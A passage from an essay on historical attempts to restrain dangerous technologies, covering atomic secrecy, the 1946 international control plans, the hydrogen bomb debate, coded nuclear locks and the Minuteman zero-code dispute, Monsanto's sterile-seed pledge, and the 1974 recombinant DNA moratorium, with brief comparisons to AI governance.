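The graphite result is the best evidence that this secrecy mattered. Later in 1940, German experimenters wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker is more doubtful. He argues that German army officials had evidence that impurities had spoiled the measurement, but preferred heavy water because sufficiently pure graphite would have been too expensive. In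 1942 the German army also decided that a bomb was unlikely to affect the war, and did not fund the industrial effort needed to make one. The secrecy may have delayed the German project, but it probably didn't determine whether Germany got the bomb.

Secrecy also misled allies. French physicists who escaped to England were already committed to heavy water, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely moderator.

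The halt in publication was also a clue that a bomb project existed. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission. He found that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* says it is unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet spies had by then obtained a British government report concluding that a bomb was feasible.

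Espionage did far more damage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, passed secrets to the Soviet Union for years. According to a summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he reported that the United States planned to test a bomb on 10 July 1945 and to use it against Japan if the test worked. Toby Ord (2022) warns against treating this history as a map for other technologies. But according to Hatz's summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he concludes from the spying that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind.

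The US government also released information deliberately. On 12 August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb was developed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, supported publication partly to define what people could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves removed a reference to a reactor problem from the second edition, and Soviet officials noticed the deletion when they compared the two editions. Even Szilard complained that the report revealed too much.

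Grace examined Szilard's efforts in a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that the study was meant to check the common story that Szilard foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk. According to Hatz, Grace found that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best, though his campaign probably helped bring about the later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their research could lead to. That seems about right. The 1939 appeal failed, but Breit's system grew out of conversations with Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner, and used much the same design.

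### How the decision passed to the state

Szilard also helped involve the government. Fearing a German bomb, he persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, and the letter, dated 2 August 1939, eventually led to the Manhattan Project, as Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons* recounts. At first the government spent little and left the physicists to themselves. But a bomb needed uranium and plutonium on an industrial scale, which no university could afford, so the US Army took over the work in 1942. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $2 billion.

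*The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a Physics Today review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, describes how the scientists' self-censorship rapidly gave way to formal state secrecy and strict compartmentalisation, under which people learned only what their own jobs required. In 1939 Fermi and Joliot-Curie could each decide whether to publish, but by 1944 the army owned the plants, the materials and the results, and it could replace a scientist who objected.

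The physicist Joseph Rotblat had confided his idea for a bomb only when war made him fear a German one. Late in 1944, at Los Alamos, he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. He no longer had a reason to take part, so he left. He is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, so his resignation could not start an argument among them, let alone a wider refusal to work on the bomb. Rotblat later wrote that the most common reason others gave for staying was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

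Other scientists tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. On 11 June 1945 seven members of the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, signed a report by a committee under the physicist James Franck. They argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts. They also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement on nuclear weapons. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

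The Franck Report came too late to have much chance of changing the decision. The Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb against Japan without warning. It then asked four scientific advisers for their views: Fermi, Lawrence, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On 16 June they replied that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political and military problems. The government therefore had scientific advice on both sides and could choose which to follow.

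Szilard's last attempt was a petition to President Truman, dated 17 July, the day after the first test. Szilard and 69 other Chicago scientists signed it. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibility before deciding. Szilard sent the petition through official channels. Groves kept it until 1 August, then passed it to Stimson's office, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. When Szilard later tried to publish the petition, the army classified it as secret. According to Physics Today, Groves had at one point wanted to imprison Szilard as a security risk, but Stimson prevented it.

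Truman might not have changed his mind even if he had read the petition. The scientists had handed over control of the bomb before settling any conditions for its use. Many had joined to build the bomb before Germany did, and they had no agreement on what would happen if Germany was no longer competing.

### The control plans of 1946

For about a year after Hiroshima, scientists had unusual influence on public policy. The most ambitious proposal was for every country to hand its dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Bohr had argued for international control as early as 1944. He had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, but neither took his advice.

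In early 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted its plan. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the drafters thought inspections alone would not work. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own all the raw material for nuclear fuel and carry out all work with military uses. Countries could still run power stations and do peaceful research. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain too great an advantage if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

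The plan was a serious attempt to deal in advance with countries that might break the agreement, but it had weaknesses. Its drafters wrongly believed that the authority could supply countries with nuclear fuel made permanently unusable for weapons. The United States would also keep working on its own bombs until the authority existed. According to an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, so it could work only if the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated.

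Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the American proposal. Baruch changed it substantially. Under his version, private companies could mine and refine uranium. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to block the punishment. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, with no comparable American disclosure at that stage. Baruch presented the plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946 and told its members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Joshua Williams, 2005).

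Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Each side wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and its uranium supplies, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. In the final vote that December, ten countries supported the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

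Baruch's changes made agreement harder, but the original plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined. Stalin would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to Soviet security. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to defend Europe and expected a long monopoly. Groves thought Soviet industry was far too backward to catch up soon, but two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

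Stalin had also already decided to build a bomb. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's summary, he told the head of the Soviet project after Hiroshima, "Ask for whatever you like." Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. By mid-1946, both the American and Soviet sides were negotiating mostly for propaganda.

American scientists had meanwhile put more effort into a domestic dispute over whether civilians or the military would run atomic energy. They won civilian control, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. But the act also empowered the commission to regulate "restricted data", which *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) calls a new and sweeping category. This gave a permanent legal basis to the wartime secrecy that physicists had begun as a temporary measure.

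### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 started a secret debate within the US government over whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". Scientists expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. Teller was its leading advocate, supported by Lawrence, the commissioner Lewis Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon. They argued that the Soviet Union would eventually get the weapon, and that without it the United States would be a second-class power at best. They also saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other.

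The Atomic Energy Commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October. None of them supported a high-priority programme to build the Super, although they gave an imaginative and concerted effort a better than even chance of producing it within five years. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) did recommend making more material for bombs and stepping up work on smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield.

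The General Advisory Committee objected to the purpose of the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. Its explosive power had no upper limit except the difficulty of delivering it, and nobody could use it only against military targets. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority statement that the United States should commit unconditionally not to develop it. They wrote that the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage, and that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide". Their case did not rely on Soviet restraint, because they argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used such a weapon, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its existing atomic bombs. They also hoped that an American refusal would set an example of limits on war.

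Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a less absolute policy, a conditional promise not to build it. They wanted the president to tell the world that starting such a programme would be wrong, and to invite other countries to join the pledge. Even without inspectors, they thought, the United States would probably detect a test by another country, which would show that the country had broken the pledge. They also thought the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs if anyone used a Super.

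In terms of the previous section's payoff table, both groups argued that a country gained little by going ahead alone, because a large stock of atomic bombs already deterred an attack. Teller and his allies thought the gain was enormous, so the two sides could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still recommended opposite policies.

Earlier regrets probably affected the committee too. On the blog Restricted Data, Wellerstein writes that many scientists saw the hydrogen bomb as a chance for the moral debate they had never had about the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant had all played leading parts in the wartime project.

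In December the members reviewed their advice, and none wished to change it. Lilienthal, by then chairman of the commission, and a majority of the commissioners agreed with them. But the commissioners told Truman, in a report printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not settle the question themselves. On 31 January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that advocates of the weapon had prevailed by arguing that the Soviet Union might already be ahead.

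The advice later harmed Oppenheimer personally. At the hearing before he lost his security clearance, he testified that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. A lawyer then asked whether the majority had written that a super bomb "should never be produced". In testimony quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer agreed that it had and conceded that the statement opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort. Scientists who watched this had good reason to be careful about advising restraint.

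### Would waiting have cost much?

In 1975 the physicist Herbert York, first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, used the test dates to work out what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. These are the main events, with the Soviet decision of 1948 added from later research.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1948 | Soviet government orders hydrogen bomb studies |
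| August 1949 | First Soviet atomic bomb test |
| January 1950 | Truman orders development of the hydrogen bomb |
| 1 November 1952 | First US hydrogen bomb test: 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | US tests a very large atomic bomb: 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet test of a bomb partly powered by fusion: about 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | US test of a hydrogen bomb suitable for aircraft: 15 megatons |
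| November 1955 | Soviet test of a comparable design: a few megatons |

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) puts the gap between corresponding American and Soviet hydrogen bomb designs at three years. People often describe the gap as less than a year because they count from the American test of 1952 to the Soviet test of 1953, but the 1953 bomb was a different and much weaker type. However, Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response* points out that an aircraft could carry the 1953 bomb, unlike the American device.

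York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) describes what might have happened if the United States had held off developing the hydrogen bomb in 1950 but kept improving its atomic bombs. In this scenario, the Soviet Union ignores the American restraint and still carries out its test of August 1953. American instruments detect the test and show that fusion was involved, and the United States starts a crash programme. York thought this programme would have gone at least as fast as the real one, because it would have had wider political support, more experimental results and much better computers. The first American hydrogen bomb test would then have come between September 1955 and April 1956.

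York considered two dates for the Soviet equivalent.

| | First US test | First Soviet test of a comparable weapon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the more probable alternative, the Soviet date is later because, York argued, Soviet physicists had learned from the American test of 1952 that a much better design existed, and may have found clues in its fallout. In the worst alternative, the two countries succeed at about the same time. York thought even this would have been safe, because turning one successful test into a large stock of weapons usually takes several years and the United States had greater production capacity. It also had its atomic bombs, including the 500-kiloton one for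 any target that seemed to need it.

In return, the world would have had some chance of avoiding the weapon, or at least of delaying it until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. York considered both leaders more interested in arms limits than their predecessors. He thought the chance of success was well below 50 percent, but that the benefit was large enough to justify a small risk.

Evidence from Soviet archives weakens part of this argument. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, German Goncharov uses Russian presidential papers to show that the Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb on 10 June 1948, more than a year before the American committee met. Soviet leaders were reacting to documents that Fuchs had handed over that March, which they took as evidence that the United States might have made major advances. An American refusal in 1950 therefore could not have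 prevented the Soviet programme from starting.

Holloway reports further evidence from Goncharov that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the 1952 test. That removes one of York's two reasons for expecting a Soviet delay. The other still partly holds, because Holloway also finds that Truman's decision and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 made the Soviet effort more urgent. Soviet physicists kept pursuing an unworkable approach until early 1954. Without the American tests they might have taken longer, but nobody can say how much.

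The archives also help to settle an old argument about the value of Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb. In 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe said that it would have been of little use, because the American ideas of that period were wrong. Teller feared that it had given the Soviet Union a head start. Goncharov's evidence supports Bethe on the main point. The information did not provide a workable design, although it did convince Soviet leaders that they were in a race.

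Soviet scientists might not have welcomed American restraint either. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* reports that Andrei Sakharov, the leading Soviet designer, twice declined to join the atomic bomb project before he was assigned to hydrogen bomb research in 1948. But he wrote in his memoirs, quoted by Physics Today (2000), that he "had no doubts" about the vital importance of a Soviet superweapon. In a passage reproduced by EncycloSearch, he judged that Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation as "a clever feint" or as stupidity, and would have exploited it.

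All this makes York's worst alternative more likely than he supposed. It weakens his main claim less, because he argued that the United States would be safe even then. The committee's majority had said much the same in 1949, without the benefit of hindsight. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and was still growing fast. York's argument is weaker on warning time. American monitors detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 with a system that was only just ready, which supports Fermi and Rabi's belief that a test would be visible. But Holloway notes that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before the test of August 1953, so relying on test detection to police a pledge would have given no warning of anything short of a test.

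Truman could not have known the Soviet dates, and American estimates had just proved wrong when the Soviets built an atomic bomb earlier than expected. But he could have asked Stalin for a mutual pledge, as Fermi and Rabi had proposed. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government ever raised an alternative with the other, and they may have missed a great opportunity for arms control. Given his record, Stalin would probably have refused or cheated, but the United States could have continued its theoretical research while it waited for an answer, so it would have lost very little by asking.

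## Code locks on nuclear weapons

The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb were asking the US government to give up a weapon. About ten years later, scientists from the weapons laboratories helped develop code locks, which the government adopted much more readily because they limited who could use a nuclear weapon without limiting the size of the arsenal.

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. A higher authority withholds the code until it authorises use, so the people who guard, load or carry the weapon can't set it off on their own initiative. A US Department of Defense manual describes these locks as one part of "use control", which also includes procedures, guards and safety rules.

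### Weapons on allied soil

By 1960 the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them mounted on allied aircraft and missiles. American law required the United States to keep custody of the weapons. Late that year, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, inspected NATO bases. By one account, they found a German or Turkish aircraft ready for take-off, with nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He planned to shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, but Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

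The committee had asked Agnew and another consultant, John Foster, to look into coded locks, and it recommended electronic ones to the president. The committee later claimed credit for the idea, but Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* cites evidence that Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had thought of it in 1957 or 1958 and not pursued it. Scientists at the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories did the early technical work.

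Custody was still loose in the spring of 1962. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a survey of allied bases, found that the American custodians at air force sites were "not guardians" of the weapons. They had to account for the weapons but did not control who entered the fenced areas around them. Allied personnel worked so closely with the weapons that they helped enforce the rule that no one, not even an American, could be alone with one.

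President Kennedy wondered whether these arrangements were legal. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way. Officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon, or that a mentally ill person might try to fire one.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the options in a memo that accompanies the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He listed four things a lock might be for, from the easiest to the hardest:

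- stopping a single "psychotic" individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner expected the available equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and to deter unauthorised use by troops. Making a seized weapon useless would take more research. He proposed electromechanical locks for longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs, and ordinary combination locks as a stopgap for weapons that were harder to modify. He proposed nothing specific for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for troops to use near the front, where an enemy was most likely to capture it.

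The narrowest of Wiesner's five programmes covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, and would have taken until June 1963. The widest covered all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters, and would cost about $23.4 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the widest on 6 June 1962 and ordered urgent research on better locks. The Joint Committee supported him but worried about putting locks on every type of weapon before anyone had experience of using the locks.

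### What commanders feared

Military commanders want a nuclear weapon to work every time they receive a valid order, and never to work otherwise. A lock helps with the second requirement but may interfere with the first. It might jam, or the code might not arrive because an attack had destroyed headquarters or cut communications. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and considered readiness more important.

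Wiesner had answers to both worries. The locks were simple, and he believed there was general agreement that they would not make the weapons less reliable. Officers at any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, headquarters could give it to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would then be as ready as one without a lock. This was a sensible concession, but it meant that even a working lock would not restrict a custodian who had the code.

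Commanders also benefited from the locks. In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) explains that the Pentagon wanted nuclear weapons close to the West German frontier, where a Soviet-led invasion might overrun them in the first days of a war. A junior officer about to lose a position might also fire one in desperation. Coded locks let the army place weapons further forward while reducing both risks.

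The locks spread slowly, even after the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no coded lock. Fitting the locks took another two years. In 1981 about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. The US Navy was the last service to accept coded control. Its submarines relied on procedures that involved several keys and most of the crew, and they got a coded system only in the 1990s.

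Britain did not use coded locks on its own bombs. The BBC programme *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force had armed its nuclear bombs with a simple key, like one for a bicycle lock, until it retired the last of them in 1998. The Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, had recommended coded locks in the 1960s. The Royal Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might disobey orders. No British officer ever set off a weapon without permission, but this is only weak evidence that trust was enough, because Britain had few weapons and unauthorised use is rare.

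### The zero-code dispute

The best-known story about nuclear locks is that for years the secret code was 00000000. It concerns the launch controls of the Minuteman, a long-range missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos, and not a lock on a warhead. Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, keeps three kinds of device apart:

| Device | Where it is | What nobody can do without the code |
|---|---|---|
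| Permissive action link | On the bomb | Arm the bomb |
| Bomber's coded switch | In the cockpit | Operate the bomb bay to release the bombs |
| Minuteman enable panel, from 1977 | In the underground launch centre | Get the missile to accept a launch command |

The devices did not all protect a weapon at once. For example, bombs in storage had their own locks switched on, but when crews loaded them onto bombers on alert, the cockpit switch protected them instead.

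The Strategic Air Command, which ran the Minuteman missiles, quietly set their unlock code to zeros, according to Blair (2004), *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*. Bruce Blair, who became a nuclear policy researcher, had been a Minuteman launch officer during his Air Force service from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Park Service. He wrote that the command was far less concerned about an unauthorised launch than about a lock that might interfere with a real order. The launch checklist told crews to check that no digit other than zero had been dialled in. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, believed he had personally ensured that the missiles had locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

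The Air Force later told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with quotations from the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the code switches were normally set to 00000000, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. A crew member unlocked the missiles by turning a switch. An instruction to insert an unlock code first appeared in the March 1978 edition. Blair also quoted the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and send it to crews with the order to fire.

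These documents support Blair's main point that until 1977 a crew could unlock its missiles without receiving a secret code from anyone else, although the rules still required two people to be present. The Air Force's statement might be true in the narrow sense that nobody has ever fired a Minuteman in war, but that would not answer Blair's charge. The manuals Blair quoted show how the locks were set but not why, so the claim that the command meant to get round a safeguard rests mostly on his word.

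Bellovin pointed out that Blair had confused the launch controls with permissive action links. Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO commands, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision about Minuteman until a feasibility study was ready. The zeros are therefore not evidence that the locks in Europe were a sham. Bellovin also argued that permissive action links had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. That seems right for Minuteman, but Wiesner listed misuse by American troops in Europe among the dangers.

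In 2004 Blair gave the impression that the Air Force changed the system because of an article he had co-written in 1977, which warned that terrorists might seize a launch centre and urged the Air Force to activate the locks. In 2015 he gave a more mundane explanation, which the official history supports. The Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer launch crews. Each crew would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one of the two crew members sleep during a shift. It then needed a technical barrier to stop the other from launching alone.

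### Why the locks lasted

Commanders were more willing to accept a lock when it gave them something they wanted. In Europe, the locks let them spread their weapons more widely, and in the Minuteman launch centres, a real code let the Air Force cut its crews.

The president had even less reason to object. A permissive action link took power away from allied governments, local commanders and anyone who might steal a weapon, and gave it to the president, who could still order the use of every weapon in the arsenal. The lock took almost nothing away from the government as long as the codes arrived on time. The government also had no customers to satisfy, unlike a company that puts filters on an AI model.

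Rivalry did little to weaken the locks, because the Soviet Union would have gained no obvious advantage by leaving its own weapons unlocked. In the terms used earlier, there was little reward for defecting. A rival's locks also benefited the United States by making an unauthorised attack less likely. In the early 1970s American scientists even gave their French counterparts guidance on developing locks, although the United States kept most of its nuclear weapons secrets from other countries.

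It also helped that very few organisations had nuclear weapons. One government owned the whole American arsenal, so a single decision could eventually apply to all of it. If hundreds of companies had been making the weapons, each would have needed its own reason to fit a lock and keep the code secret.

This explanation applies only where the owner withheld the code. The Minuteman panels were installed years before they restricted anyone, so dating the restriction from their installation would overstate how long it lasted.

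### Sterile seeds

Monsanto, a large developer of genetically modified crops, came close to acquiring a genetic lock on seeds that suited its interests just as well, and promised not to sell it. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and the seed company Delta & Pine Land patented a method for making a crop's seeds sterile, which critics named "Terminator". Farmers could grow and sell the crop but could not replant its seed, so they would have to buy more the next year. That spring, Monsanto announced that it intended to merge with Delta & Pine Land.

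The protests lasted 18 months, according to *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) by ETC Group, a campaigning organisation. In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, publicly committed not to commercialise sterile seeds in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro* (1999). He addressed the letter to Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, who had raised concerns with Monsanto's board that June. Graham, in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, thinks Conway's rebuke mattered most, but adds that Monsanto's image and share price were suffering and that the technology's commercial potential was uncertain.

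Like the coded lock, seed sterility would have increased its owner's control, and few organisations had the technology. But farmers could refuse it, because they can buy other seed and had allies who could embarrass the company, whereas a bomber crew has to accept whatever lock its government fits. The explanation for the nuclear locks therefore also needs the condition that the people restricted are unable to refuse.

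Monsanto's pledge was a creator restriction that limited the company's own freedom, so one might have expected the company to abandon it. At first, though, Monsanto gave up very little by making it. Shapiro pointed out that Monsanto did not yet own any sterile-seed technology, that the Delta & Pine Land method was at least five years from market, and that its usefulness was "speculative". He also left open the possibility of a different lock, which would switch off only the added genetic trait and leave the seed fertile.

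Monsanto's 2005 report on its pledges described the commitment as covering sterile seeds "in food crops", which would have left out cotton, grass and trees. The Ban Terminator Campaign, a coalition supported by more than 370 organisations, noticed the change, and ETC Group (2006) published letters showing how the company responded. Monsanto's British office first insisted that nothing was new, and quoted a sentence from the 1999 letter about not ruling out future development, but that sentence referred to methods that do not make seeds sterile. Two days later the same office said that the pledge covered all the company's crops. Three days after that, head office restated the commitment without the limit, added the word "Period", and apologised for the confusion.

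Monsanto said it had only meant to distinguish sterile seeds from other genetic locks. ETC Group did not believe this, because a company representative had described the policy in the same narrower terms a month earlier. Either way, campaigners could catch the change because the 1999 promise was public and plainly worded. Monsanto also faced outside pressure from what ETC Group (2006) called a de facto moratorium on the technology, then six years old, under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity.

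The original merger fell through, but Monsanto agreed in August 2006 to buy Delta & Pine Land for about $1.5 billion and completed the purchase in 2007. The Department of Justice required the sale of a cotton-seed company and other assets as a condition of the deal (*Justice Department Requires Divestitures in $1.5 Billion Merger*, 2007). The purchase gave Monsanto an interest in the patent it had promised not to exploit, but it never sold sterile seeds.

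## The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA

In 1974, the biologists who developed recombinant DNA, the technique later used to make genetically modified crops, asked their colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments. No one had yet sold a product made with it. The pause lasted about seven months, until safety rules replaced it. The authorities loosened those rules over the following years.

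A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for making a protein. Biologists can make recombinant DNA by joining a gene from one organism to a carrier, a small piece of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. The bacteria then copy the added gene too, and may make its protein. Drug companies now produce insulin this way. In the 1970s biologists usually used the bacterium *E. coli*, which they knew well. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so biologists worried that an added gene might spread.

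### A halted experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who was teaching there, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Pollack feared putting genes from a possible human cancer virus into a bacterium that lives in people, and that he called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

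Many of the people entering the field had trained as chemists or geneticists and had little experience with germs. They handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug to protect them. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the later dispute, thought their technique often reflected their hurry to make discoveries.

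Berg was annoyed by the call, but he consulted colleagues and decided not to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, explains that Berg's group made the DNA in 1972 but never took that next step. One laboratory's restraint was enough at that point, because few others could have done the experiment. That changed in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described a much easier method at a scientific meeting. Berg later told Grace that making such combinations could now "literally be a high school science experiment".

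The scientists at the meeting voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. A smaller majority voted to publish the request, which brought the issue to a much wider audience. The academy then asked Berg to chair a committee.

### The letter of July 1974

The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

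- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

The 11 signatories asked for caution in adding other animal DNA to bacteria, but not for a pause. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early the next year. The group included Boyer, his collaborator Stanley Cohen, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might suffer.

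The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. According to Grace, the committee had kept the list of experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

Many scientists protested, but they seem to have complied. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, reports no known violation of the voluntary pause. Nobody enforced it, and many laboratories could have broken it. The planned meeting probably helped, since scientists could expect a decision within months. The field was also small, and its leading figures had signed the letter. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach now, partly because competition and commercial pressure are stronger.

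The absence of known violations is weaker evidence of compliance for countries that kept their research secret. The Soviet Union had recently begun a covert biological weapons programme, and nobody inspected its laboratories.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The international meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg's committee had invited about 150 participants, 60 of them from outside the United States. They were mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and some scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

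The historian Matthew Cobb (2025) notes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that few women attended the meeting, almost everyone was white, and nobody came from China or the global South. Critics whom Grace cites also complained that the organisers had left out experts in public health and the environment. These experts would have known more about how an escaped organism might spread, and had less to gain from the research.

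The participants disagreed sharply about the danger. Watson had changed his mind since signing the letter and now wanted everyone to get on with their experiments. During one discussion he shouted that "we can't even measure the fucking risks!" Others thought this was the reason for caution.

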